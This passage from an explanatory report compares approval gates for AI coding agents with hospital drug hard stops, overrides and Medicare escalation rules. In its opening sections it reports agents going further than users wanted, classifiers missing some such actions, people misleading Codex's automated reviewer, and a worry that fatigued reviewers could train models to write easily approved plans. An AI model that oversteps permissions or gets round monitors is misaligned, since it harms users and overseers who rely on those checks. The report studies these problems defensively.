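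The classifier runs a quick first check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower second check of whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested the March 2026 version on 10,000 real actions by its staff and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
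| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second check prevents about 780 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. That is worthwhile if the dangerous action deletes an afternoon's work, but not if it deletes a company's customer records. The 17% is also imprecise because it is based on about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

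In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Under the current rules, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and an approval normally covers only one action. Users can also forbid actions in conversation, but a written rule is safer because, in a long session, the classifier may lose track of the instruction when the program shortens its record of what the user said.

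When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can look for another way to do the job, though Claude Code instructs it not to try to get around the block. A mistaken block often means only another attempt, whereas an unanswered prompt can hold up the work all night. This makes *D*, the loss from blocking a harmless action in the earlier formula, much smaller. The classifier can therefore reasonably block an action on weaker evidence than a person would need if refusing meant ending the work.

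Codex handles refusals in a similar way. In OpenAI's illustration, the automated reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user got three prompts instead of 720. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent went too far. However, Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the reviewer and that it isn't shown what the agent does inside the sandbox.

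After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes as soon as she approves an action. The user may therefore be deciding on the same kind of command that the testers usually approved, though a rare prompt after several blocks should get more attention than one of dozens in a day. Runs without a user interface no longer end at this point. The agent skips the blocked action and continues with whatever else it can do.

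The automated reviewer can also fail to answer, for example if its server times out. Anthropic made the system fail closed in this case, so the action is blocked. This is less disruptive than blocking an action because an engineer is asleep, since the server will probably be back within minutes. But if the failures were frequent, users might get annoyed enough to turn the gate off.

Anthropic released auto mode as an option, then made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. By November, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan. Organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, as do runs without a user interface. A shared project can't turn auto mode on for everyone who opens it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Some manual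 prompts now let the user approve the command and switch to auto mode, which gives a tired user a safer alternative to turning off all the checks.

The change should greatly reduce interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between them. At Gusto, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions, so it was not approving everything. Comparing the 25% bypass rate with the rate after August would show whether people bypass prompts less once most of them are gone, but not whether the waiting or the frequency of the prompts had led people to bypass them.

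### Designing the gate around the reviewer

Auto mode responds to reviewer fatigue by replacing the reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that companies should instead design agents around what a reviewer needs to do the job well. In their view, current systems make people worse at supervising over time. A user has to do her own work while checking an agent that acts faster than she can read. As she does less of the work herself, she may lose the skill to notice when the agent does it badly.

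The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. This is a serious problem for auto mode, because a user who gets three prompts in 10,000 actions won't be tired of them but may have little idea what the agent has been doing when one appears. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 incidents involving AI agents and found cases in which people had stopped supervising while the agent was still working well.

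Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if a company trains its models to treat approvals as a sign of good work, tired reviewers will teach them to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Later reviewers would then find it even easier to approve without thinking. This could happen without anyone intending it, but the paper doesn't show that it has.

The proposed remedies cover both the software and the workplace. The agent could finish a sensible unit of work and present all its changes together, or ask the reviewer to write down her own view before showing its recommendation. Employers could require breaks, rotate reviewers and stop judging them by output. They could also assign the review to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. That would be a big change for coding agents, whose reviewer is nearly always the person waiting for the work.

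Some of these ideas are likely to fail if the user can switch the gate off. A user who already finds the prompts tiresome won't welcome having to say what evidence would change her mind. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. Extra questions are more practical where an employer controls the settings, and where auto mode has already removed most of the prompts. The two approaches can work together, with the classifier handling routine actions and a well-rested colleague reviewing the few that could do serious damage.

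One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine's user only has to judge a result, while an agent's user has to authorize actions as they happen. So far, people seem to be adapting by checking less. The testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and experienced users approve everything automatically more often than new ones do. Some of the paper's evidence of declining skills is less convincing here because it comes from different tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

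Planting harmless test errors is probably the most useful of their proposals, because it measures whether reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic's tester study did this once per person, but an employer could do it regularly. A few tests would be enough to identify the worst cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous commands would catch at least three out of five tests about 94% of the time, while one who catches 13.6% would do so only about 2% of the time. The employer could then give a struggling reviewer a break or fewer requests. If it punished people for poor results instead, they would learn to look for the tests and might refuse harmless commands to be safe.

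Companies may soon have to produce this kind of evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes that banks state how much each agent does on its own and let others test the claim. A bank that claimed a person approved every important action would fail the test if its logs showed "reflexive acceptance". A 97% approval rate wouldn't prove reflexive acceptance, since a careful reviewer of mostly harmless requests would also approve nearly all of them. The bank would need to record how long reviewers took and how many planted errors they caught.

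## Hospital hard stops and the overrides around them

Doctors dismiss warnings much as coding-agent users approve prompts without reading them. But if a hospital makes a warning impossible to dismiss, a patient may go without a drug she needs. Hospitals have therefore tried to build stops that are hard to ignore but that staff can override in an emergency.

### Warnings that doctors dismiss

When a doctor prescribes a drug that seems to clash with the patient's allergies or other medicines, the hospital's ordering software usually shows an alert. The doctor can override most alerts with a click or two. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts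 based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates elsewhere can exceed 90%.

A high override rate may only mean that most alerts are wrong, just as a high approval rate may only mean that most commands are harmless. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) therefore set out to review whether doctors were right to override alerts as well as how often they did. But false alarms can also make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter.

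Some false alarms come from poor design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It goes off if doctors start before the pharmacists have finished their part, when they can do nothing useful about it. Better alerts are possible. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports that in a 2022 and 2023 trial of alerts about newer blood thinners, only 16 of 243 alerts were false alarms caused by incomplete data. That trial apparently didn't use hard stops, and randomized trials of hard stops seem to be rare.

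### The Philadelphia trial

Brian Strom and colleagues published a trial of an alert in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. The alert was meant to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, which runs the two hospitals where the trial took place. Doctors therefore had more reason to heed this alert than most others.

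The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, into two groups. If someone in the first group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once, they saw a message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past it by stating that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. Because of these two options, Strom's team called the alert a "nearly hard stop". For the second group, the hospitals kept their usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination.

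| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analyzed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician reordered within 10 minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

Clinicians abandoned an order about four times as often when they met the hard stop. But four patients in that group had to wait for a drug they needed right away, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board ended the planned seven-month trial about three weeks early, in February 2007.

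The board had originally rejected the trial as unethical because it was sure the hard stop would work and half the clinicians would be left without it. It later approved the trial on the condition that the researchers watch for harm and stop early if they found any. Without that monitoring, the hospitals might have adopted the alert for everyone and never connected it with the delays.

The four delays don't prove that the hard stop did more harm than good. At an abandonment rate of 13.5%, clinicians in the first group would have abandoned about 26 orders instead of 111. The hard stop therefore prevented about 85 more orders, with one known delay for every 21 prevented. If a delay were as bad as a serious bleed, about 5% of those 85 orders would have had to cause serious bleeds for the hard stop's benefit to equal its harm. If a delay were half as bad, the figure would be about 2.4%. Penn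 Medicine reported that none of the four patients came to harm, although Strom told HealthExec that the alert had "later caused harm".

The ten-minute measure also makes the comparison less certain. A clinician who reordered the drug after fifteen minutes counted as having abandoned it. In the usual-practice group, a pharmacist's call might have come too late to count, even if it changed the prescription. Penn Medicine also reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

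The hospitals dropped the hard stop and kept the pharmacist's call. One advantage is that the pharmacist has to start the conversation. With the hard stop, a busy resident had to call the pharmacist, and a three-day delay suggests that nobody followed up on the blocked order. The software could have alerted a pharmacist to any blocked order still unresolved after an hour. Where one dose is safe, it could also have released that dose and held the rest, just as the agent in the 2 a.m. example could rename a table and leave the deletion for later.

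### The medicine cabinet at Vanderbilt

Nurses in American hospitals get many drugs from computerized cabinets. Normally, a pharmacist checks the doctor's order first, and the cabinet then lists the drug under the patient's name. In an emergency, a nurse can use an override to take certain drugs without waiting for the check.

On 26 December 2017 Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, asked for something to calm her before a scan. A doctor's order for the sedative Versed reached the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. RaDonda Vaught, the nurse who went to fetch it, couldn't find it under Murphey's name because the cabinet listed it by its generic name, midazolam. She used the cabinet's override, typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for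 breathing. She injected it and left Murphey unmonitored. At 3:29 staff called for emergency help, and Murphey died the next day.

The pharmacist had approved the request ten minutes before the hospital's timeline shows the override, so Vaught didn't need to bypass an absent reviewer. But an approval doesn't help someone who can't find it. An AI agent could have the same problem if an engineer approved a table's deletion under its old name and the agent looked for permission under the new one.

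The override was one of several failures. The cabinet's screen displayed a red box warning that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap had a warning about paralysis. Vecuronium is also a powder that the nurse has to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. Vaught admitted she hadn't rechecked the name on the vial.

Vaught told the state nursing board that the hospital had instructed nurses to use overrides because a new records system was causing delays at the cabinets. Nurses needed an override even to fetch a bag of fluids, she said, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. Another former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, confirmed the delays and said nurses could use overrides to get past them. Vanderbilt neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were routine. Vaught said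 Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days, LAist reported. At that rate, a unit with 20 patients would produce about 133 overrides a day. Nurses who see the same red box when fetching a bag of fluids have little reason to think harder when it appears before they take out a paralytic.

Prosecutors called the override reckless. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide and neglect, and she received three years' probation, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death*. She also lost her nursing license. Vanderbilt received no punishment, although a state investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital bore "a heavy burden of responsibility".

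### What hospitals and cabinet makers changed

After the death, Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the list of drugs that nurses could get by override. It kept rocuronium, another paralytic, on the list because doctors may need it immediately to put a breathing tube into a patient. Hospital staff told federal inspectors that the risk of delay outweighed the benefit of more restrictions. This is a reasonable way to draw up such a list because it accounts for the harm a delay would do as well as the danger of the drug, though a nurse could still take rocuronium by mistake.

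In the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the hospital promised inspectors that it would monitor patients more closely after they receive dangerous drugs, train staff, and check five randomly chosen patient records from each unit every week for three months. Monitoring would help after any drug error, whether or not the nurse had used an override.

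The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that collects error reports from hospital staff, focused on the search box. Its *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* argued that the same error could happen anywhere because these cabinets' weaknesses are common. Since 2019, ISMP has recommended that nurses type at least five letters of a drug's name when using an override. Requiring even three would probably have prevented Vaught's mistake, because "VER" doesn't match vecuronium.

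The two main manufacturers moved slowly. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* reported in 2022 that Omnicell had added a five-letter search but left it off by default, while BD had raised its default to three letters. By then ISMP had received at least seven more reports of staff choosing the wrong drug after typing three letters or fewer. One, weeks after Vaught's arrest, involved the same two drugs. Hospitals don't have to report most mix-ups, so these reports can't show whether the longer searches have made mix-ups less common.

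Five letters may not be enough either. ISMP's *Call to Action* cites a 2024 study of hospital drug lists, in which the most similar pair of high-risk drugs most often shared their first six letters. ISMP now recommends software that requires users to keep typing letters until only one drug matches.

Longer searches meant to improve safety can also cause delays. A nurse near Atlanta told KFF Health News that she spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. She finally took it from an old unpowered cart kept for power cuts. In an emergency, that delay could have hurt the patient.

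### How the exception becomes routine

Patient records have a similar override, often called "breaking the glass". A doctor who lacks permission to open a record can authorize herself, usually by giving a reason, and the system logs what she did. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that hospitals need the override because care is too unpredictable for fixed permissions to cover every case. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger can't wait for an administrator to add her to the care team.

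Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs and found that staff used these exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons in it were uninformative or came from a preset list. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian research on access control in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

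An override can become routine without anyone misusing it. Suppose a hospital gives nurses access only to patients on their own ward, then starts lending nurses to other wards on busy days. The borrowed nurses have to "break the glass", or use the emergency override, to do their ordinary work. The work gets done and nothing bad happens, so the hospital sees no urgent need to fix the permissions. New staff learn the override as part of the job, and someone snooping on a neighbor's record becomes hard to distinguish from the hundreds of nurses using it to care for patients.

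Nurses have also found ways around barcode checks. A nurse is supposed to scan the drug and the patient's wristband at the bedside so the computer can confirm that they match. In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues documented 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts, or scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them round together.

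*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which drew on observations in four Dutch hospitals, defines workarounds as informal and temporary, but they can last a long time. *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, published 17 years after Koppel's study, found nurses leaving the computer in the corridor, memorizing what to give, or working from a printout and signing the electronic record before or afterwards. Hospitals cause some of these workarounds. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists missing or faulty barcodes, poor network connections and device shortages among the obstacles. Telling a nurse to follow the procedure doesn't help her give the drug if the wristband won't scan.

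### Which limits work

Hospitals can limit which items an override covers, ask for a reason, or review each use later. The strongest measured result is from the Philadelphia trial, where clinicians could get past the alert only by giving one accepted reason or making a phone call. They still reordered the drug within ten minutes after 43% of the alerts, half the rate under usual practice. The trial tested both requirements together, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

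Asking for a reason is more useful if giving it makes the person notice a mistake. ISMP recommends asking why a nurse needs a dangerous drug or, for a paralytic, whether the patient is on a ventilator. A nurse who means to fetch a sedative for a patient who is awake and waiting for a scan would have good cause to stop at the ventilator question. "Urgent need" fits every drug in the cabinet, so giving it as a reason is less likely to expose the mistake. ISMP bases its advice on how errors happen, but gives no measurement of how many errors the question prevents.

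Shortening the override list should help because a nurse can't take vecuronium by override if the cabinet won't release it. The total effect is harder to predict. If the list leaves out drugs that nurses often need quickly, they may keep private supplies or borrow another patient's dose, and the hospital would lose the record as well as the check.

Reviewing every override works only if there are few of them. At five minutes each, one person could review 500 overrides in about a week, but checking 50,000 self-authorized records would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation, also found that a complete audit would be impossible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

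Random checks can still catch people who misuse the override repeatedly. If a hospital reviews a random 2% of uses, someone who snoops 20 times has a 33% chance of having at least one of them reviewed. The reviewer must also be able to recognize snooping. IMY, Sweden's privacy authority, considers log reviews ineffective unless reviewers have guidelines on what improper access looks like.

Hospitals can make these reviews manageable by removing needless prompts. The AMA, the main American doctors' association, advises against putting a break-the-glass prompt on every hospital employee's medical record, and would keep it for employees who ask for it. The Norwegian thesis recommends designing access around how care actually proceeds, which could mean giving a borrowed nurse access when her shift on the new ward begins. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log were a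 useful starting point for such changes, so even a justified override can help the hospital improve normal access.

### Clicking through and going around

| Gate | How staff could get past | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drug alert | Dismiss it | Usually clicked through |
| Philadelphia hard stop | Give the accepted reason or phone the pharmacist | Abandoned 57% of orders and repeated the rest within ten minutes |
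| Medicine cabinet | Use the override | Reportedly went around the pharmacist every day |
| Patient record | Authorize themselves | Often went around the normal permissions |
| Barcode check | Scan a copy, or scan at another time or place | Went around the bedside check |

Staff mostly clicked through a stop when one person could clear it immediately, and worked around it when the normal route depended on a colleague, a working device or a permission that hadn't arrived. Users of coding agents do both. The two failures occurred together at the cabinet, where nurses bypassed the pharmacist by clicking through a warning.

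Working around a safety check can leave a less accurate record than using an official override, even an overused one. When a doctor dismisses an alert, the log correctly records that she saw it and went ahead. But if a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband in the corridor, the log records a bedside check that never took place, and an investigator may then rule out the mistake that harmed the patient.

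An approval gate for AI agents should therefore have an official emergency override if waiting could do serious damage. Suppose a payment system fails at 3 a.m., and the engineer on duty can't reach the colleague who must approve the agent's repair. The override could let the agent restart the system or restore the last working version, but not delete customer data. To use it, the engineer might have to state whether a backup exists. The override could expire after an hour, and her colleague could review the whole episode the next morning. If engineers used it every night, the company should change the normal approval rule or add another reviewer.

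## Medicare drug requests that pass to a second reviewer

Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people, relies on private companies to run its drug plans, and a patient sometimes needs her plan's approval before it will pay for a drug. She can't override the plan the way a nurse can override a drug cabinet in an emergency. But if the plan misses its deadline, the law treats the request as refused and requires the plan to send it to an independent reviewer, so the patient gets an appeal without having to ask for one.

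### One urgent request

Suppose a doctor asks a Medicare drug plan at 9 a.m. on Monday for urgent approval of a blood thinner. Under the federal rule for urgent requests, which FindLaw reproduces, the plan has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to answer. If the plan misses that deadline, it must send the file by 9 a.m. on Wednesday to the independent reviewer, which works under contract to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

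A refusal at 8:55 on Tuesday could leave the patient worse off than silence, which would get her file to the independent reviewer by Wednesday. After a refusal, the file would stay with the plan, and she would have to ask it to reconsider. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and responsibility for making redeterminations* (2022) gives the plan up to 72 hours for an urgent appeal and seven days for an ordinary one. Even if she filed an urgent appeal within minutes, a second refusal might not arrive until Friday morning, and she would then have to write to the independent reviewer herself.

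A plan that is running late therefore has a reason to refuse, much like an English council on day 55. Refusing keeps the case within the plan, and some patients won't appeal. Medicare removes part of this incentive when a plan has restricted a patient's access to certain drugs because it considers the patient at risk of misusing them. If the plan upholds any part of the restriction on appeal, it must forward the case to the second reviewer, even if it answered on time. Forwarding every refusal would give that reviewer far more work.

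The rules give plans few ways to delay a deadline. In an urgent appeal, a plan that needs medical records must ask for them within 24 hours, and asking doesn't extend the deadline. If a patient wants an exception to the plan's usual coverage, the first 24-hour limit starts only when her doctor's supporting statement arrives. But if the statement hasn't arrived after 14 days, the plan has one more day to decide without it.

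Some plans that combine Medicare with Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, follow a weaker rule on first requests for the care they cover. According to FindLaw, if such a plan doesn't answer a first request, the only result is that the patient can appeal. If it doesn't answer the appeal, it has to forward a Medicare case to a second reviewer. The weaker rule is less help to a patient who is too ill to appeal.

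### Late cases and reversals

CMS used the forwarded cases to rate plans. One measure was the number of late cases sent to the independent reviewer per 10,000 members, according to Q1Medicare, a website about Medicare drug plans. Another was how often the reviewer agreed with the plan's refusals. The table gives the thresholds for the best and worst ratings in 2020, using figures from the federal health department (HHS, 2019).

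| Measure and rating | Health plans with drug coverage | Drug-only plans |
|---|---|---|
| Late cases per 10,000 members, five stars | 8.1 or fewer | 3.7 or fewer |
| Late cases per 10,000 members, one star | More than 119.4 | More than 35.2 |
| Refusals upheld, five stars | 94% or more | 94% or more |
| Refusals upheld, one star | Less than 71% | Less than 80% |

A one-star health plan with 100,000 members would have forwarded at least 1,195 late cases. In 2017, the threshold for one star had been only 23.9 per 10,000 members, or 239 cases for a plan that size. The increase doesn't prove that plans in general got slower, because CMS set the thresholds by grouping plans with similar scores, and a few very late plans could change them a lot.

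These rates can't be used to calculate the share of requests that plans answered in time, *a* in the earlier formula, because their denominator is members rather than requests. A rate of 8.1 per 10,000 members would mean that 1% of requests were late if 10,000 members made 810 requests, but 10% if they made 81.

The independent reviewer overturned at most 6% of refusals at five-star plans, but more than 29% at one-star health plans. There doesn't seem to be a separate figure for forwarded cases. Staff at the plan may not have examined a late request properly, which should make reversals more common. But reversals could also be less common, because forwarding includes everyone whose request was late, while patients who choose to appeal probably have stronger cases than average.

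### Plans that reported their own lateness

CMS relied on each plan to identify and forward its late cases, so a plan could improve its rating by breaking the rule and withholding some. Suppose a health plan with 100,000 members had 500 late cases. If it forwarded them all, its rate would be 50 per 10,000, which earned two stars in 2020. Forwarding only 80 would lower the rate to 8 per 10,000, which earned five stars.

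Chavez-Valdez explains in *2022 Quality Bonus Payment Determinations and Administrative Review Process* that the law requires CMS to pay bonuses to Medicare's private health plans that earn at least four stars overall. Lateness was only one of many measures in that rating, but it could affect whether a plan near the cutoff received a bonus.

CMS tried to catch plans that sent in too little. It had been cutting ratings after audits, and some companies complained that only a few plans were audited each year. According to CMS's *Medicare Part C & D Star Ratings*, the agency responded by checking every company's data, starting with 2016.

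CMS's 2018 audits found plans that broke the forwarding rule by sending on overdue drug requests and appeals too slowly or not at all, according to slides from HCCA (2019), an association for health-care compliance staff. Other plans hadn't contacted doctors for needed information or had sent refusal letters without adequate reasons. A rushed refusal might well have these faults, but there don't seem to be public figures on how often plans refuse just before the deadline.

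In April 2019, CMS (2019) announced that it would drop both drug measures from the 2022 ratings. Its formal reason was low statistical reliability, meaning too much of the difference between plans came from chance. For example, if a drug-only plan with 20,000 members typically has 10 late cases a year, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 17. Under the 2020 thresholds, the plan would get five stars in a good year and three in a bad one. CMS also worried that its data checks might not be enough to make the measures reliable.

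CMS said it would keep watching for late decisions through audits, surveys and complaints, and could still fine a plan or end its contract. But it stopped the industry-wide check of drug plans' timeliness after collecting the 2019 data. Plans still had to forward late requests to the second reviewer, but they no longer faced a public penalty for doing so.

CMS will remove the similar measures for health plans' appeals from the ratings in 2029, according to Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage*. The American Hospital Association (2026) says CMS made the wider set of cuts to remove measures of administrative processes and measures that don't help patients tell plans apart. Patients may well ignore such measures when choosing a plan, but a rating that affects bonuses can still give the plan a reason to answer.

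### When the second reviewer is busy too

Escalation can't get more requests answered than the second reviewer has time to judge. Suppose two engineers each receive 50 approval requests an hour from their own agents and can judge 60. If one goes home ill, the other receives 100 requests an hour and can still judge only 60, so escalation cuts the number that go unanswered from 50 to 40. If she takes requests in order of arrival, about 20 of those 40 will be from her own agents, and she would have answered them without escalation.

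The same event can also overload both reviewers. If each misses 10% of requests for unrelated reasons, only 1% go unanswered. But if the first reviewer's 10% all come during outages, when every agent asks for help at once, and the second reviewer then misses 80% of the requests that reach her, 8% go unanswered. Similarly, a manager in the same time zone is a poor backup for an engineer who is asleep at 2 a.m. Medicare's independent reviewer is a separate organization, so a staff shortage at one plan doesn't slow it down, but a surge in late cases at many plans would.

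The second reviewer also needs the full file. If the plan never asked the doctor why the patient needs this drug, the independent reviewer has to find out or decide without knowing. A colleague asked to approve a command with no explanation has the same problem, and she may approve something that a refusal would have stopped.

The earlier cost estimates can include this risk. If reviewers answer 90% of requests and catch 80% of the harmful ones, and a harmful action costs $50,000, the average loss is about $49 per request when unanswered requests are refused (fail-closed). Suppose the unanswered 10% instead go to a second reviewer, who answers 90% of them but, without the file, catches only half of the harmful ones. The average loss rises to about $57. She would have to catch about 84% for escalation to do better than refusal. If a harmful action costs only $500, escalation cuts the average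 loss from about $4.40 to $1, even without the file, because she lets so much harmless work continue.

Escalation is easier to justify for Medicare drug requests than for most approval gates, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without a drug she needs. But forwarding her request to a second reviewer doesn't get her the drug while she waits, since Medicare treats the request as refused until someone reverses that decision.

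If the independent reviewer also refuses the request, it must tell the patient about her right to a hearing before an administrative law judge, provided enough money is at stake, according to eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules. The judge normally has 90 days to decide. *Timeframes for deciding an appeal of an IRE reconsideration*, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, applies that limit to hearings that follow a written decision from the independent reviewer, so it doesn't help a patient whose reviewer never issues one. An AI approval gate that gives three reviewers ten minutes each in turn has the same gap after half an hour, unless its designer has specified what happens when none of them answers.

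### Escalation chains for AI agents

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services, gives the most detailed instructions for building such a chain. In its design, the program running the agent pauses and sends the approval software a code that identifies the paused step. When the reviewer decides, the software returns the code with the decision. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the program escalates the request or, typically, blocks the action.

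The timer forwards the request, which avoids one weakness of the Medicare system, where the late reviewer has to report herself. AWS also recommends logging when the reviewer was notified, when she replied and whether the request was forwarded. A company could use these records to calculate its share of late answers without trusting the reviewers.

To address the missing file, AWS suggests saving the agent's reasoning, its data and the likely consequences before notifying anyone. For reviewers who can't log in to the approval software, it suggests web links that expire quickly. The first reviewer's link may expire before the second reviewer opens it, so the program should create a new link whenever it escalates a request.

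The agent also has to keep running while it waits. On one AWS service, if an agent waits in a way that stops it from responding to health checks, the service ends its session after 15 minutes. Two reviewers with ten minutes each could take longer than that, so the second might approve an action after the agent has stopped running.

Escalation moves requests from one person to another without reducing the number of requests. A drug plan can't control how often its members fall ill, but a company can slow down its agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, builds on this by proposing a separate cap on each reviewer's load for each level of risk.

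Suppose two reviewers can each take at most 40 requests an hour, and the agents send 100. Both reviewers are full, so passing requests between them doesn't help, and the system has to delay 20 by slowing or pausing the least important agents. If one reviewer goes home, it has to delay 60. At the earlier cost of $40 for each harmless request blocked, delaying 20 requests an hour could cost up to $800 an hour, which would easily pay for a third reviewer. The company can then see what delay costs, but it may not notice the risk of hurried approvals until something goes wrong.

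The cap is hard to choose because a reviewer might manage 60 routine requests an hour but only five changes to a payment system, so the framework separates levels of risk. Another of its suggestions is to plant known errors among the requests and compare how many reviewers catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. If they caught 80% at 30 requests an hour but only 50% at 60, a cap of 60 would be too high, even if they answered every request. A manager who cares mainly about output would still be tempted to raise the cap.

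None of these designs for agents seems to have a published test. AWS gives no results for its escalation chains, and the framework includes no trial of its load cap. Medicare's regulation dates from 2005, but it covers every drug plan, so there is no comparison group to show whether forwarding makes plans answer faster or gets patients better decisions.

A company could run a small trial on its own approval gate. It could send a random half of the requests that the first reviewer did not answer to a second reviewer and refuse the rest. If it also sent her some harmless copies of dangerous commands, it could count how much useful work she saved and how many of the copies she approved.
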